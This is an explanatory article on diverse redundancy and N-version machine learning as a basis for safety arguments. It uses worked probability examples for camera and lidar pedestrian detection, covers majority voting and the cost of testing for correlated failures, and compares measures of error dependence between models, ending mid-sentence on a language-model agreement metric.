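# Diverse redundancy and N-version machine learning as a safety argument

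## What a diverse-redundancy argument claims

Diverse redundancy means giving two or more channels the same job but having them do it in different ways, so that a single cause is less likely to make them all fail. A channel is a complete path from input to output that can perform the function by itself, such as a camera with its own image-recognition network. N-version machine learning applies this idea to learned models. Engineers build several models in different ways, run them on the same task and use all their results to decide the output.

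Aviation, rail signalling and nuclear power have long used diverse redundancy to protect against broken parts and, less certainly, against design mistakes. It can also be the basis of a safety argument, a structured set of claims, reasons and evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The argument is that nobody can show that any single channel is good enough, but harm follows only if all the channels fail at once. It also relies on the claim that simultaneous failure almost never happens, which is the difficult part to establish.

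### From spare parts to separate programs

Redundant hardware protects against wear and accident. If a sensor breaks, or a stray particle flips a bit in a processor's memory, an identical unit carries on. This works because such faults occur more or less at random. Identical copies don't protect against a design fault, because every copy contains it. A program that fails once on a given input will fail on it every time until somebody repairs the fault, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini explain in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001). Copies that receive the same input therefore fail together.

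The same is true of trained networks. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, showed a network the same image 10,000 times and got the same output every time. They did not go on to test two identical networks, because they expected such a pair to reveal only random hardware upsets. If the training data contained nobody in a wheelchair, a second copy of the network has the same gap as the first.

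This is the difference between replication (several copies of one design) and diversity (several designs for one job). Replication can still protect against some design faults if the copies receive different inputs or run in different states. Littlewood and colleagues cite operating records from Tandem's fault-tolerant computers, where two loosely synchronised copies of the same software survived 82% of software-caused failures, since many of those failures arose only in a particular state of the machine. Ammann and Knight's *Data Diversity* uses this effect deliberately by running the program again on a slightly altered input. In their experiments, the program failed again on the altered input with a probability between 0 and 99%, depending on the fault.

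Diversity in the full sense is older than electronic computers. Charles Babbage recommended that two people do the same calculation. In the 1970s Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis applied the idea to software as N-version programming. Separate teams write two or more programs, called versions, from one specification. All the versions run on every input, and a component called the adjudicator produces a single result from their outputs by voting, comparison or priority. The later form of the method, which Avizienis (1990) describes in *Software Fault Tolerance*, adds rules that isolate the teams from one another and explicit requirements for diversity among their products.

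The method assumes that people who work differently will write different programs, and that those programs will fail on different inputs. Isolating the teams guarantees only that they work differently, but the method improves safety only if the programs fail on different inputs. Industry has been somewhat cautious about this reasoning. Airbus put diverse software into the A320, A330 and A340 families, but according to Littlewood and colleagues, the certification of those aircraft did not rely on it. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because it judged that keeping teams apart would restrict the conversation between software and system engineers that catches errors in requirements. Both companies used different processors in their redundant computers.

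### Why the idea appeals for learned components

Conventional safety engineering depends on understanding the system. Developers specify what the system must do, show that the specification meets that need and that the code meets the specification, and use tests to support the reasoning. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that this is infeasible for most learned components. No specification defines what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. A network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights, and no reviewer can establish that it is correct by reading them. Testing cannot make up for this, because showing that a single system meets the failure rates expected of airliners, and perhaps of driverless cars, would take about 115,000 years of testing.

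One approach is to leave the learned component unproven and guard it with something simple. For example, a conventional navigation system can override a drone's learned controller at the edge of its permitted airspace, and engineers can assure that system by conventional methods. Protecting pedestrians is harder because the guard has to detect them. Bloomfield and Rushby are "torn" between crude guards that engineers can assure, such as automatic emergency braking, and capable guards that use machine learning and so raise the same assurance problem as the component they guard.

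Diversity looks like a third option because each part seems to need only modest reliability. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in 100 million demands. Bloomfield and Rushby present this calculation and call it simplistic, but it explains the appeal of diversity, since testing can support the figure for each system and multiplication then gives the much lower joint failure rate. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) gives a more cautious reason, which is that diversity protects against uncertainty, and says engineers use more of it where uncertainty or the consequences of failure are greater. Learned perception involves both high uncertainty and serious consequences of failure.

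Machida, in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems*, observes that separate implementations can cover one another's errors, except for fundamental errors in the specification, which they all inherit. Unlike a program, a learned model has no such specification, and its training data serves that purpose instead. Models that two teams train on the same collection of street scenes therefore inherit its omissions and labelling mistakes, however different their networks are. The shared collection is a common cause, meaning a single condition or mistake that makes several channels fail.

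### A car with a camera and a lidar

A car might detect pedestrians through two channels. The camera channel has a camera and a network that finds people in the images. The lidar channel has a laser scanner, which measures distances by timing reflected light, and separate software that finds people or obstacles in the scanner's cloud of points. An adjudicator receives both outputs and determines whether the car brakes. Because the sensors work on different physical principles, this arrangement is more diverse than two programs reading the same input. Littlewood and colleagues call it functional diversity, and give the example of an aircraft that estimates its speed with several kinds of instrument.

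Failures are counted per encounter with a pedestrian who is in the car's path or about to enter it. A channel fails in an encounter if it does not report the pedestrian early enough for the car to avoid a collision. Missing the pedestrian in one video frame is not a failure if the channel detects them in later frames soon enough. The car fails if the adjudicator's output does not report the pedestrian early enough. A coincident failure occurs when both channels fail in the same encounter, whether from a common cause, such as heavy fog, or by chance, such as when the camera faces the sun while dirt covers the lidar. Braking when no pedestrian is there is also a fault and can cause accidents, but it needs to be counted separately.

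*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes a real vehicle of roughly this kind, a modified golf cart with a stereo camera, a lidar and an object-detection network. Its problems in the laboratory illustrate several of the points below.

### Accuracy, uncertainty and a bound on failures

Engineers combine models for different purposes, and it is easy to mistake success at one for success at another. One purpose is to improve average accuracy. An ensemble, which averages the outputs of several trained networks or puts them to a vote, is usually right more often than its members. Another is to detect uncertainty, because disagreement between models is a reason to slow down or hand over control. A third is to bound dangerous failures, which means justifying a claim that the car will fail to detect pedestrians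 no more often than a stated rate.

Doran and Reif's small experiments show the difference between combining networks' outputs to improve accuracy and comparing them to detect possible errors. They trained networks on 60,000 images of handwritten digits and tested them on 10,000 more. Two of the networks had the same architecture and differed only in the number of bits used for weights and activations. Individually, they classified 99.58% and 99.61% of the test images correctly. Adding their outputs together raised accuracy to 99.63%. When their answers were compared instead, the networks gave different answers on 0.30% of the images, which the system could mark as undecided. Both gave the right answer on 99.46% and the same wrong answer on the remaining 0.24%.

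Those 24 images are the ones that matter for safety, because nothing in the output shows that they were misclassified. If the two networks had erred independently at their measured rates, they would on average have both misclassified fewer than one image in the test set. Comparing their outputs did reduce undetected errors from 0.39% for the better network to 0.24%, which is useful but far less than multiplying the two error rates would predict. Classifying digits is different from detecting pedestrians, and two nearly identical networks trained on the same data are only weakly diverse. Still, the same pair produced better accuracy, a usable warning signal and persistent shared errors.

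Only the bound is a safety argument. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome work that makes AI systems more reliable but say that it "does not amount to assurance", which needs a rationally justified limit on failures. An ensemble's average accuracy can rise because it does better on pedestrians who are easy to detect in daylight, even if its channels still miss the same pedestrians at night. Disagreement warns of trouble only when at least one channel has detected something. If the camera and the lidar both miss a person, their outputs agree and look the same as they would on an empty road.

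### The five premises

The safety claim for the two-channel car is that, within a stated area and range of conditions, it misses at most one pedestrian in a specified number of encounters. The argument for this claim needs five premises.

1. Each channel can do the safety task alone.
2. Each channel has a known, bounded failure rate.
3. Coincident failures are rare enough for the target, and there is evidence that they are.
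4. The adjudicator turns one channel's failure into a safe output.
5. Premises 1 to 4 stay true in the real operating conditions and after changes.

The requirement that each channel be able to do the task alone excludes some designs that look redundant in a block diagram. Some proposals for automated driving add a second system that checks planned manoeuvres against safety rules, but this system uses the same model of the surroundings as the primary one. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if the perception software misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian is also missing from the shared model, so the checker cannot protect them. Such a car has only one channel for detecting pedestrians. The golf cart had a subtler weakness. Its lidar was there partly to cover the camera's blind spot, but in one laboratory case the lidar failed to detect an obstacle there or located it inaccurately.

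Of the parts of the argument, testing can most plausibly supply the failure rate of a single channel, provided the rate claimed is not very low. For the software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, the British regulator accepted a figure of one failure in 1,000 demands. Such a system has a fairly definite job, however, and a failure rate applies only to a particular product in a particular environment. Littlewood and colleagues stress that test cases must be statistically representative of the demands that arise in use. A camera channel's record on dry suburban roads does not bound its failure rate in a wet city at night, and a benchmark score that counts objects in single images does not measure the rate of missed pedestrians per encounter.

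Most of the dispute is about coincident failure. The argument needs the probability that both channels fail together to be low enough. It does not strictly need failure independence, the condition that one channel's failure leaves the probability of the other's unchanged. Dependence is tolerable if its strength is known, and channels that tended to fail on opposite inputs would do better than independent ones. But measuring rare joint failures directly requires the heavy testing that diversity was supposed to avoid, and assuming independence has looked unsafe since John Knight and Nancy Leveson's 1986 experiment with separately written programs. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate independence, although they allow that tests can support modest confidence in it or reveal its absence. They doubt it because some situations are hard for everyone. In San Francisco, a car with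 a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw them under a self-driving Cruise taxi, which then dragged the victim for several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether any test set would have included such an event.

Two good channels are of little use if the adjudicator combines their outputs badly. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car carried cameras, radar and lidar, and its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Over the following seconds its software kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown, and a priority scheme favored first one sensor and then another, so the tracker never established where she was going. With only two channels, a disagreement also leaves no majority. Machida's formula for two models that read the same input counts the system as failed only when both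 are wrong, which assumes the system can tell which of two conflicting answers is right. A car could brake whenever either channel detects a person, but then it would also brake for the false alarms of both. The golf cart shows why this matters, since a single braking instruction, even a spurious one, brought it to a complete stop before it could accelerate again.

Conditions and software both change after the evidence has been collected. The cart's detection network worked in simulation, but in the test room it often mistook a printed picture of a car on a panel for a bed. Retraining can also introduce errors that are hidden by a better overall score. In a separate experiment, Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that sorted computer-network traffic into clean sessions and attacks. Its accuracy on 170,603 test sessions rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it misclassified 784 sessions, under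 half a per cent of the total, that it had previously classified correctly. They call these regression faults. In the car, the camera network might detect a class of pedestrians that the lidar misses, and an update could make it miss them too, even as its own score improves. Bloomfield and colleagues did not study whether this happens with cameras and lidars, but their observations gave them no grounds for ruling it out.

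## Calculating the benefit when failures are dependent

Suppose the camera channel and the lidar channel each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 encounters, and the car brakes if either detects someone. If the failures are independent, the car misses one pedestrian in a million encounters. If they are dependent, the calculation also needs the error correlation, which largely determines the result when failure rates are low.

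### Two channels

Score each channel 1 for an encounter in which it fails and 0 for any other. If both channels have the same failure probability p, each score averages p. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both channels fail, so the average of the product is the joint failure probability. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The error correlation, written ρ (rho), is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A score that is 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so the covariance is ρp(1 − p) and

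P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

The p² term is the independent result, and the rest is the cost of dependence. With p = 0.001 the formula gives these values:

| ρ | Joint failure probability | Joint failures per million encounters | Chance that one channel fails when the other has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 11 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 101 | 10% |
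| 0.6 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 600 | 60% |
| 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 100% |

A correlation of 0.01, which most statistical work would treat as zero, makes joint failure eleven times as frequent here as it would be if the channels failed independently. At 0.6, the second channel prevents only four in ten of the first channel's failures. When ρ is much larger than p, the joint failure probability is roughly ρp. Making both channels ten times more reliable then makes the pair only ten times more reliable, rather than the hundred times expected under independence, unless the correlation also falls.

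The scale of ρ is awkward at these failure rates. Two channels that never fail together have a correlation of about −0.001, so the range from independence to perfect complementarity is only about 0.001 wide. When the channels have different failure probabilities, p² becomes the product of the two probabilities and p(1 − p) becomes the product of the two standard deviations. The correlation then cannot reach 1. If one channel fails once in 1,000 encounters and the other once in 100, ρ is at most about 0.31, and at that value the worse channel fails every time the better one does. A moderate correlation can therefore mean that the worse channel adds nothing, which is one reason to use other measures alongside ρ.

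### Why isolated teams still fail together

Channels that share a sensor or a training set fail together for obvious reasons. Dependence between versions whose developers never met is less obvious, but Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, explained it by assuming only that some inputs are harder than others.

They treat each development as a random draw from the population of all programs that developers might write to a given specification. The difficulty function θ(x), which they call the intensity of coincident errors, is the proportion of that population that fails on input x. The same idea applies to trained models. Draws might differ in their random starting weights or architecture, while the population depends on whatever the developers hold fixed, including the training data if the models share it.

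Take two versions drawn independently. On a particular input x they both fail with probability θ(x)², and knowing that one has failed on x reveals nothing about the other. In this sense the teams are perfectly independent. But the car does not meet one particular input. It meets inputs at random, so the joint failure probability is the average of θ(x)² over everything it meets. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance:

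P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ).

The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that can occur is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if they were independent. The results are correlated because the coins share the condition, even though neither coin affects the other.

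The effect is much larger when failures are rare. Suppose a version fails with probability 0.0001 on 99% of encounters and 0.0901 on the remaining 1%, perhaps those at night in heavy rain. Its average failure probability is still 0.001, but two such versions fail together with probability 8.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is 81 times the probability if their failures were independent. Ninety per cent of failures occur in the hard 1% of encounters, so a failure by one version is strong evidence that the encounter is hard, in which case the other version has a 9% chance of failing too. *Odds Law* (2026) relates this model to the correlation ρ, which equals the variance of the difficulty divided by p(1 − p). In this example, ρ is 0.08.

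The example also shows that a better average score may not reduce joint failures. If the developers eliminated every failure on the easy 99%, each version's failure probability would fall from 0.001 to 0.0009. The joint failure probability would stay at 8.1 × 10⁻⁵, because practically all of it comes from the hard encounters. A gap in shared training data is worse. If one pedestrian in 10,000 is of a kind that every model misses, the joint failure probability cannot fall below 10⁻⁴, however many models the engineers add.

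Image classifiers seem to face inputs of very unequal difficulty. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) compared networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that for many images, either all the networks were right or all were wrong. It identified this uneven difficulty as an important cause of the similarity between networks, and found that differences between models matter mainly on images of intermediate difficulty.

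The model provides an explanation but rarely a number. Littlewood and colleagues point out that estimating θ(x) would take many independently developed programs, which no ordinary project has. This obstacle is smaller for learned models, because training twenty networks is much cheaper than writing twenty flight-control programs, but the estimate still requires labelled examples of the hard inputs.

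The result is also an average over all the pairs that a process might produce. A particular pair may fail on completely different inputs without refuting the model. For the pair that goes into the car, what matters is the covariance of its own two failure records, as in the first formula. Averages can also hide part of the benefit. Littlewood and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a second version only halves the mean failure probability, from 10⁻³ to 5 × 10⁻⁴, but improves the figure that developers can claim with 99% confidence from 10⁻² to 10⁻³. This would happen if good versions all shared the same few faults while the extra faults of bad versions were scattered. Diversity would then mainly protect against an unusually bad version.

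### Two methods with different weak spots

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both versions come from the same process, with the same difficulty function. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, removed that assumption. If the developers must use different methods, A and B, then each method has its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance:

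P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose method B has the same profile as the method in the example above, but its hard 1% is somewhere else, such as low sun instead of rain at night. B then has only a one in 10,000 chance of failing where A has a 9% chance, and vice versa. The joint failure probability drops to 1.9 × 10⁻⁷, about a fifth of the probability under independence and less than a four-hundredth of the probability for two versions from method A.

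However, this benefit is sensitive to overlap. If a tenth of A's hard encounters are also hard for B, the joint probability rises to about 8.3 × 10⁻⁶, eight times the independent figure. The pair does as well as it would under independence only if the overlap is no more than one in a hundred. A camera and a lidar with mostly different weaknesses can easily exceed that overlap if they share one, such as dense fog.

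Nobody has a good way to justify a negative covariance in advance. Littlewood and Miller found one in data from an experiment that used deliberately seeded errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. In data from ordinary separately written programs, the covariance was positive. Littlewood and colleagues also doubt that a negative covariance can be assumed for channels with different sensors. Different sensors are a good reason to expect fewer shared hardware failures, but they don't show that the developers of the two channels found different situations hard.

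A mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of the two unmixed pairs, because θ_Aθ_B can never exceed the average of θ_A² and θ_B². Mixing the methods therefore cannot increase the probability of joint failure if the two unmixed pairs are equally good, but it can if one method is much worse. Suppose method B fails on 10% of encounters whatever the conditions. Its failures are then independent of A's, but the mixed pair fails with probability 10⁻⁴, compared with 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ for two versions from method A. Low correlation helps only if the second channel is reliable enough, particularly on the inputs where the first fails.

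Littlewood and Miller also showed how to allocate methods among versions when the system fails only if every version fails. With five versions and three equally good methods, for example, using A for two versions, B for two and C for one is better than using A for three and B and C for one each. These results apply to finished versions, whereas *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software* examines the trade-off in debugging, which makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

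### Majority voting among three

A common way to avoid braking for every false alarm is to add a third channel and follow the majority. However, if only one channel detects a pedestrian, the other two can outvote it.

The vote fails when at least two of the three channels fail. Adding up the three pairwise joint probabilities counts each triple failure three times, so two of those counts have to come off again:

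P(at least two fail) = P(1 and 2) + P(1 and 3) + P(2 and 3) − 2P(all three).

With independent failures and p = 0.001, this is about 3 × 10⁻⁶, three times the figure for two channels when either can trigger the brakes. With dependent failures, the pairwise correlations are not enough to calculate it, because they don't determine the probability that all three channels fail together. The two cases below both have p = 0.001 and a correlation of 0.6 between every pair. The numbers are encounters per million, rounded.

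| | Most favourable case | Least favourable case |
|---|---|---|
| All three fail | 600 | 200 |
| Exactly two fail | 0 | 1,200 |
| Exactly one fails | 1,200 | 0 |
| The majority fails | 600 | 1,400 |
| Any given version fails | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The vote can therefore fail with a probability anywhere from about 6 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.4 × 10⁻³, and the upper end is 40% worse than a single version. Voting helps by outvoting a version that fails alone. In the least favourable case, no version fails alone, and pairs of failing versions outvote a correct one.

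*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), in a review of voting theory, states the general point that individual competence and pairwise correlation do not determine a majority's accuracy, although they do allow best-case and worst-case bounds like the ones above. Eckhardt and Lee had similar doubts about reducing dependence to one coefficient, so they used the whole difficulty function. Still, a majority vote errs at most twice as often as its average member, according to the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). For three versions the limit is one and a half times, because the vote fails only when at least two versions fail.

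This calculation counts any two failures as a failure of the vote. If the two failing versions give different wrong answers, the adjudicator has no majority and can at least report a problem. Eckhardt and Lee count that as a failure too, because they conservatively assume that nothing else could take over the critical function. The distinction matters for a car, which can often slow down. But when the versions only decide whether a pedestrian is present, there is just one possible wrong answer, so two failing versions always agree.

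In *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, Machida derived the condition under which a majority vote of three models beats the best of the three. The inputs on which only the best model fails, where voting corrects its error, must outnumber those on which only the other two fail, where voting overrides its correct answer. Machida calls the condition necessary, but under his formula it is also sufficient, since the difference between the two counts is the gain from voting. The least favourable case above fails the condition, because no version ever fails alone and the other two wrongly outvote each version 400 times per million.

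Machida's own example does not meet the condition. He trained a neural network, a random forest (a collection of decision trees) and a support vector machine (a method that separates classes with a boundary) on the same 60,000 images of handwritten digits. On 10,000 test images, their accuracies were 98.91%, 97.07% and 97.04%. The usual formula for independent versions predicts 99.85% accuracy for a majority vote. Accounting for the overlaps Machida measured reduces this to 98.07%, which is worse than the neural network alone. The overlaps imply that the network was the only model to err on 20 images, while the other two both erred on 104 images that the network got right. At least one model was right on 99.34% of the images, including most of those where the majority vote would fail.

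Much larger panels can have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 language models answered 84.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the assumption that wrong answers match was close to true for these models. The comparison is partly unfair to voting, because choosing the best model requires knowing which one it is. Machida makes the same point and still sees a case for three versions in a new environment where nobody knows which model will do best.

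Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule that making the three versions in a two-out-of-three system as different as possible solves the problem of dependent failures. Littlewood and colleagues add that one can construct three methods, equally reliable on average, whose combination does worse under majority voting than three versions from a single method.

### What more versions can buy

Adding versions helps as long as no input causes too many of the programs to fail. Eckhardt and Lee worked through an example in which about 99% of inputs never cause a failure, no input causes more than a tenth of all programs to fail, and the average program fails with probability 2 × 10⁻⁴. A majority vote of five versions reduces failures about a hundredfold, but would reduce them more than 100,000-fold if failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, compared with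 five under independence.

If no input causes half or more of the population of versions to fail, a majority vote is better on average than a single version. On any input that causes more than half to fail, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the failure probability reaches its minimum at seven versions and then rises. In another, the only difficult inputs are ones on which 60% of programs fail, so every added version makes the system worse.

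This explains why two recent results appear to disagree. *Odds Law* measures a correlated panel by how closely the share of correct votes clusters around its average. By that measure, a panel with correlation ρ is never worth more than 1/ρ independent voters, so at ρ = 0.1 a thousand members count as about ten. It also notes that the majority still converges on the right answer if no shared factor makes most members wrong. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) finds instead that the error rate of a correlated majority cannot fall below a certain level. In its model, the agents share a component of judgment that varies continuously, so there are always some cases in which it misleads most of them. For agents that are right 80% of the time, correlations typical of openly available models from different families leave between 21% and 90%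 of a single agent's error, however many agents vote. Which result applies to a set of pedestrian detectors depends on whether there are pedestrians whom most of the detectors miss, and the average correlation is not enough to determine that.

### The testing burden

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) calculates how much testing developers would save by testing redundant channels separately instead of testing the complete system.

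The calculation starts from German road deaths in 2019, about one per 250 million kilometres. In the most favourable case, an automated car has to be ten times safer than that, and perception errors may account for half of its remaining fatal accidents. Perception may therefore cause at most one fatal accident per 5 billion kilometres. To show this with 95% confidence, the car has to drive about three times that distance, or 15 billion kilometres, without a fatal accident caused by perception, because a car that only just missed the target would have a 5% chance of doing so by luck. At one labelled frame every ten metres, that distance requires 1.5 × 10¹² frames. Labelling them would cost at least 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's gross domestic product in 2019. Several of the inputs are the researchers' own rough choices, and their least favourable case needs 15,000 times as many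 frames.

Suppose the car has two channels, either of which can detect the danger alone. If they fail independently, each may fail once in about 71,000 kilometres, since the square of that rate meets the target. Testing both channels separately takes 52.2 million frames, which is a large but feasible project. If their failures have a correlation ρ of 0.01, the probability that both fail is roughly ρp, where p is the failure probability of each channel, so each may fail only once in 50 million kilometres. Testing then takes 36.9 billion frames, about 700 times as many as under independence. Adding a third channel reduces the requirement to 1.54 million frames if failures are independent, but only to about 5 billion if the correlations are 0.01.

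Gottschalk and colleagues consider even a correlation of 0.01 optimistic, and the most diverse networks in their experiments had correlations close to 0.6. With a value of 0.6, the same calculation gives about 2.2 × 10¹² frames. At that correlation, testing the two channels separately would take more data than testing the complete system, because each channel needs its own test set and a slightly higher confidence level.

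The figure of 52.2 million frames, which assumes independence, also leaves out the testing needed to show that the channels are independent. The reduction in testing holds only if ρ is about as small as p, here around 0.000014. An estimate of a correlation from N trials has a random error of about 1/√N, so reducing the error to the size of p takes a number of trials proportional to 1/p², and p² is the target rate for the whole system. Even if the true correlation is exactly zero, showing that it is small enough takes about 2.7 divided by the target rate, or nearly 14 billion kilometres of driving. Testing the whole system directly takes 3.0 divided by the target rate, or 15 billion kilometres.

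Other measures of dependence have the same problem as correlation. Suppose engineers collect failures of the camera channel and check whether the lidar failed as well. To show with 95% confidence that the lidar fails in no more than 1% of these cases, they need about 300 camera failures in which the lidar never failed. If the camera fails once in 50 million kilometres, collecting 300 failures takes 15 billion kilometres, the same distance that direct testing required. The rate of joint failures can only be estimated from data on joint failures, and these occur no more often in tests that sample ordinary driving than in normal use.

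Butler and Finelli had reached a similar conclusion about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures at the reliability levels that life-critical systems need.

Engineers could collect 300 camera failures in weeks by testing mostly at night and in rain, when failures are common, or by staging encounters that defeat the camera. The result would depend on how well those failures represent the ones in ordinary driving. Gottschalk and colleagues refused to discount apparently harmless frames for this reason, since some fatal accidents with driver-assistance systems began in situations that a person would not have thought critical. Engineers could also make the second channel so simple that it may contain no faults. The calculation would then use the probability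 that the channel is fault-free instead of the correlation. Both approaches rest on assumptions that driving data alone cannot prove. Gottschalk and colleagues accept such indirect arguments, provided that engineers can and do check the assumptions.

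## Measuring whether two models fail together

When two models classify the same labelled inputs, the results fit into a table of four counts. Suppose there are 10,000 test images, each model is wrong on 500 of them, and both are wrong on the same 300.

| | Model B right | Model B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| Model A wrong | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

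In the formulas below, a is the number of images that both models get right (9,300), b the number that only B gets wrong (200), c the number that only A gets wrong (200), d the number that both get wrong (300), and N the total number of images.

| Measure | Formula | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-fault rate | d/N | 0.03 | How often both models fail |
| Disagreement | (b + c)/N | 0.04 | How often exactly one model fails |
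| Conditional failure rate | d/(c + d) | 0.60 | How often B fails when A has failed |
| Ratio to independence | dN/((c + d)(b + d)) | 12 | How many times more often both fail than independent models would |
| Error correlation, ρ (also called phi) | (ad − bc)/√((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)) | 0.58 | How closely the two right-or-wrong records rise and fall together |
| Cohen's kappa (error consistency) | (observed − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement) | 0.58 | How much of the possible agreement beyond chance the models reach |
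| Yule's Q | (ad − bc)/(ad + bc) | 0.97 | How strongly a failure by A raises the odds that B fails |

These values seem to contradict one another mainly because the measures divide by different things. Disagreement of 0.04 suggests that the two models are almost identical, a double-fault rate of 0.03 suggests that they rarely fail together, and a Q of 0.97 suggests that when one fails, the other almost certainly does too. Disagreement and the double-fault rate divide by all the images, most of which are easy for both models, while the conditional failure rate divides only by A's failures. The ratio of 12 compares the 300 joint failures with the 25 expected under independence.

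For a safety argument, the double-fault rate matters most because it directly estimates the joint failure probability if the test images represent real operation. The ratio to independence is hard to compare across pairs of models because its maximum depends on the error rate. Here the ratio cannot exceed 20, but it would be 600 if each model failed on one in 1,000 inputs and they still shared 60% of their failures.

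Q is a rescaled odds ratio. The odds that B fails are 300 to 200 when A fails and 200 to 9,300 when A is right, so they are about 70 times higher when A fails. In *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (2003), Kuncheva and Whitaker recommend Q because it is easy to calculate and is zero for independent models. They also note that ρ is never larger in magnitude than Q. The gap becomes very wide at low failure rates. Two models that each fail once in 1,000 inputs and share only a tenth of their failures have a ρ of 0.10 and a Q of 0.98.

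### Why raw agreement misleads

The models in the example agree on 96% of the images, meaning that both are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each 99% accurate and never fail on the same image agree on 98%. By raw agreement, the pair with no joint failures looks more alike than the pair with 300, because accurate models are both right most of the time.

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compares the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people, correcting for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. Its measure, error consistency, applies Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between human raters, to right-or-wrong records. Two independent models with 95% accuracy would both be right on 0.95² of the images and both wrong on 0.05², so their expected agreement is 0.905. If two 95% models instead agree on 0.96 of the images, they exceed this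 by 0.055 out of a possible 0.095, which gives an error consistency of 0.58. Two 99% models that agree on 0.98 of the images score −0.01.

Kappa equals ρ when the two models have the same error rate, as here. Suppose instead that A is wrong on 500 images and B on 2,000, including all of A's 500. B then adds nothing to A if either model can trigger the brakes, yet kappa is only 0.35 and ρ only 0.46, while Q is 1. Geirhos and colleagues left ρ out of their comparison because they considered correlation unsuitable as a measure of agreement. But a safety argument needs the probability of joint failure rather than a measure of agreement, and ρ is used to calculate that probability.

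*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa as a copying probability. Suppose B copies A's result, right or wrong, with some probability and otherwise succeeds or fails independently at A's error rate. Kappa equals that probability, so in the example B behaves as if it copied 58% of A's results. If the models have different accuracies, kappa is the copying probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the mismatch, so a low value may reflect different accuracies rather than different failures.

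The mismatch has no effect if the reference model is right on exactly half of the test inputs, so Klein and colleagues recommend choosing inputs that meet this condition. Engineers comparing candidates for a second channel could collect a set of images, half of which the first channel gets right. However, the joint failure rate on such a hard test set would not be the rate in ordinary driving.

Error consistency is least stable for the accurate models that a safety argument needs. If exactly one model makes no errors, kappa is zero regardless of how the other performs, and if neither makes any, kappa is undefined. In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, Klein and colleagues found that 95% confidence intervals were still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials, and wider for models close to perfect accuracy. Even with 10,000 images, if each model fails on only ten, one more or one fewer joint failure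 changes ρ by about 0.1.

### When both models give the same wrong answer

None of the measures so far accounts for which wrong answer each model gave. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out this limitation of kappa, and *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) adds that two systems can differ greatly in how they divide up the inputs they both misclassify without affecting error consistency.

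An adjudicator that compares outputs can detect two conflicting wrong answers, such as when one model labels a stop sign as a speed limit and the other labels it as a billboard, but it can't detect two identical ones. Engineers who plan to compare outputs should therefore split the 300 joint failures into those where the models gave the same wrong answer and those where they gave different ones. For outputs such as positions, they also need a rule for what counts as the same answer. If two detectors place a pedestrian on the pavement when she is in the road, they have made the same mistake for the purpose of braking, even if their coordinates differ slightly.

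Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, include this distinction in a measure for language models that answer multiple-choice questions. They call it CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. It has the same form as kappa,

CAPA = (observed − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement),

but different definitions of agreement. For each question, one multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, the probability that the models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. With k options per question, the expected agreement is

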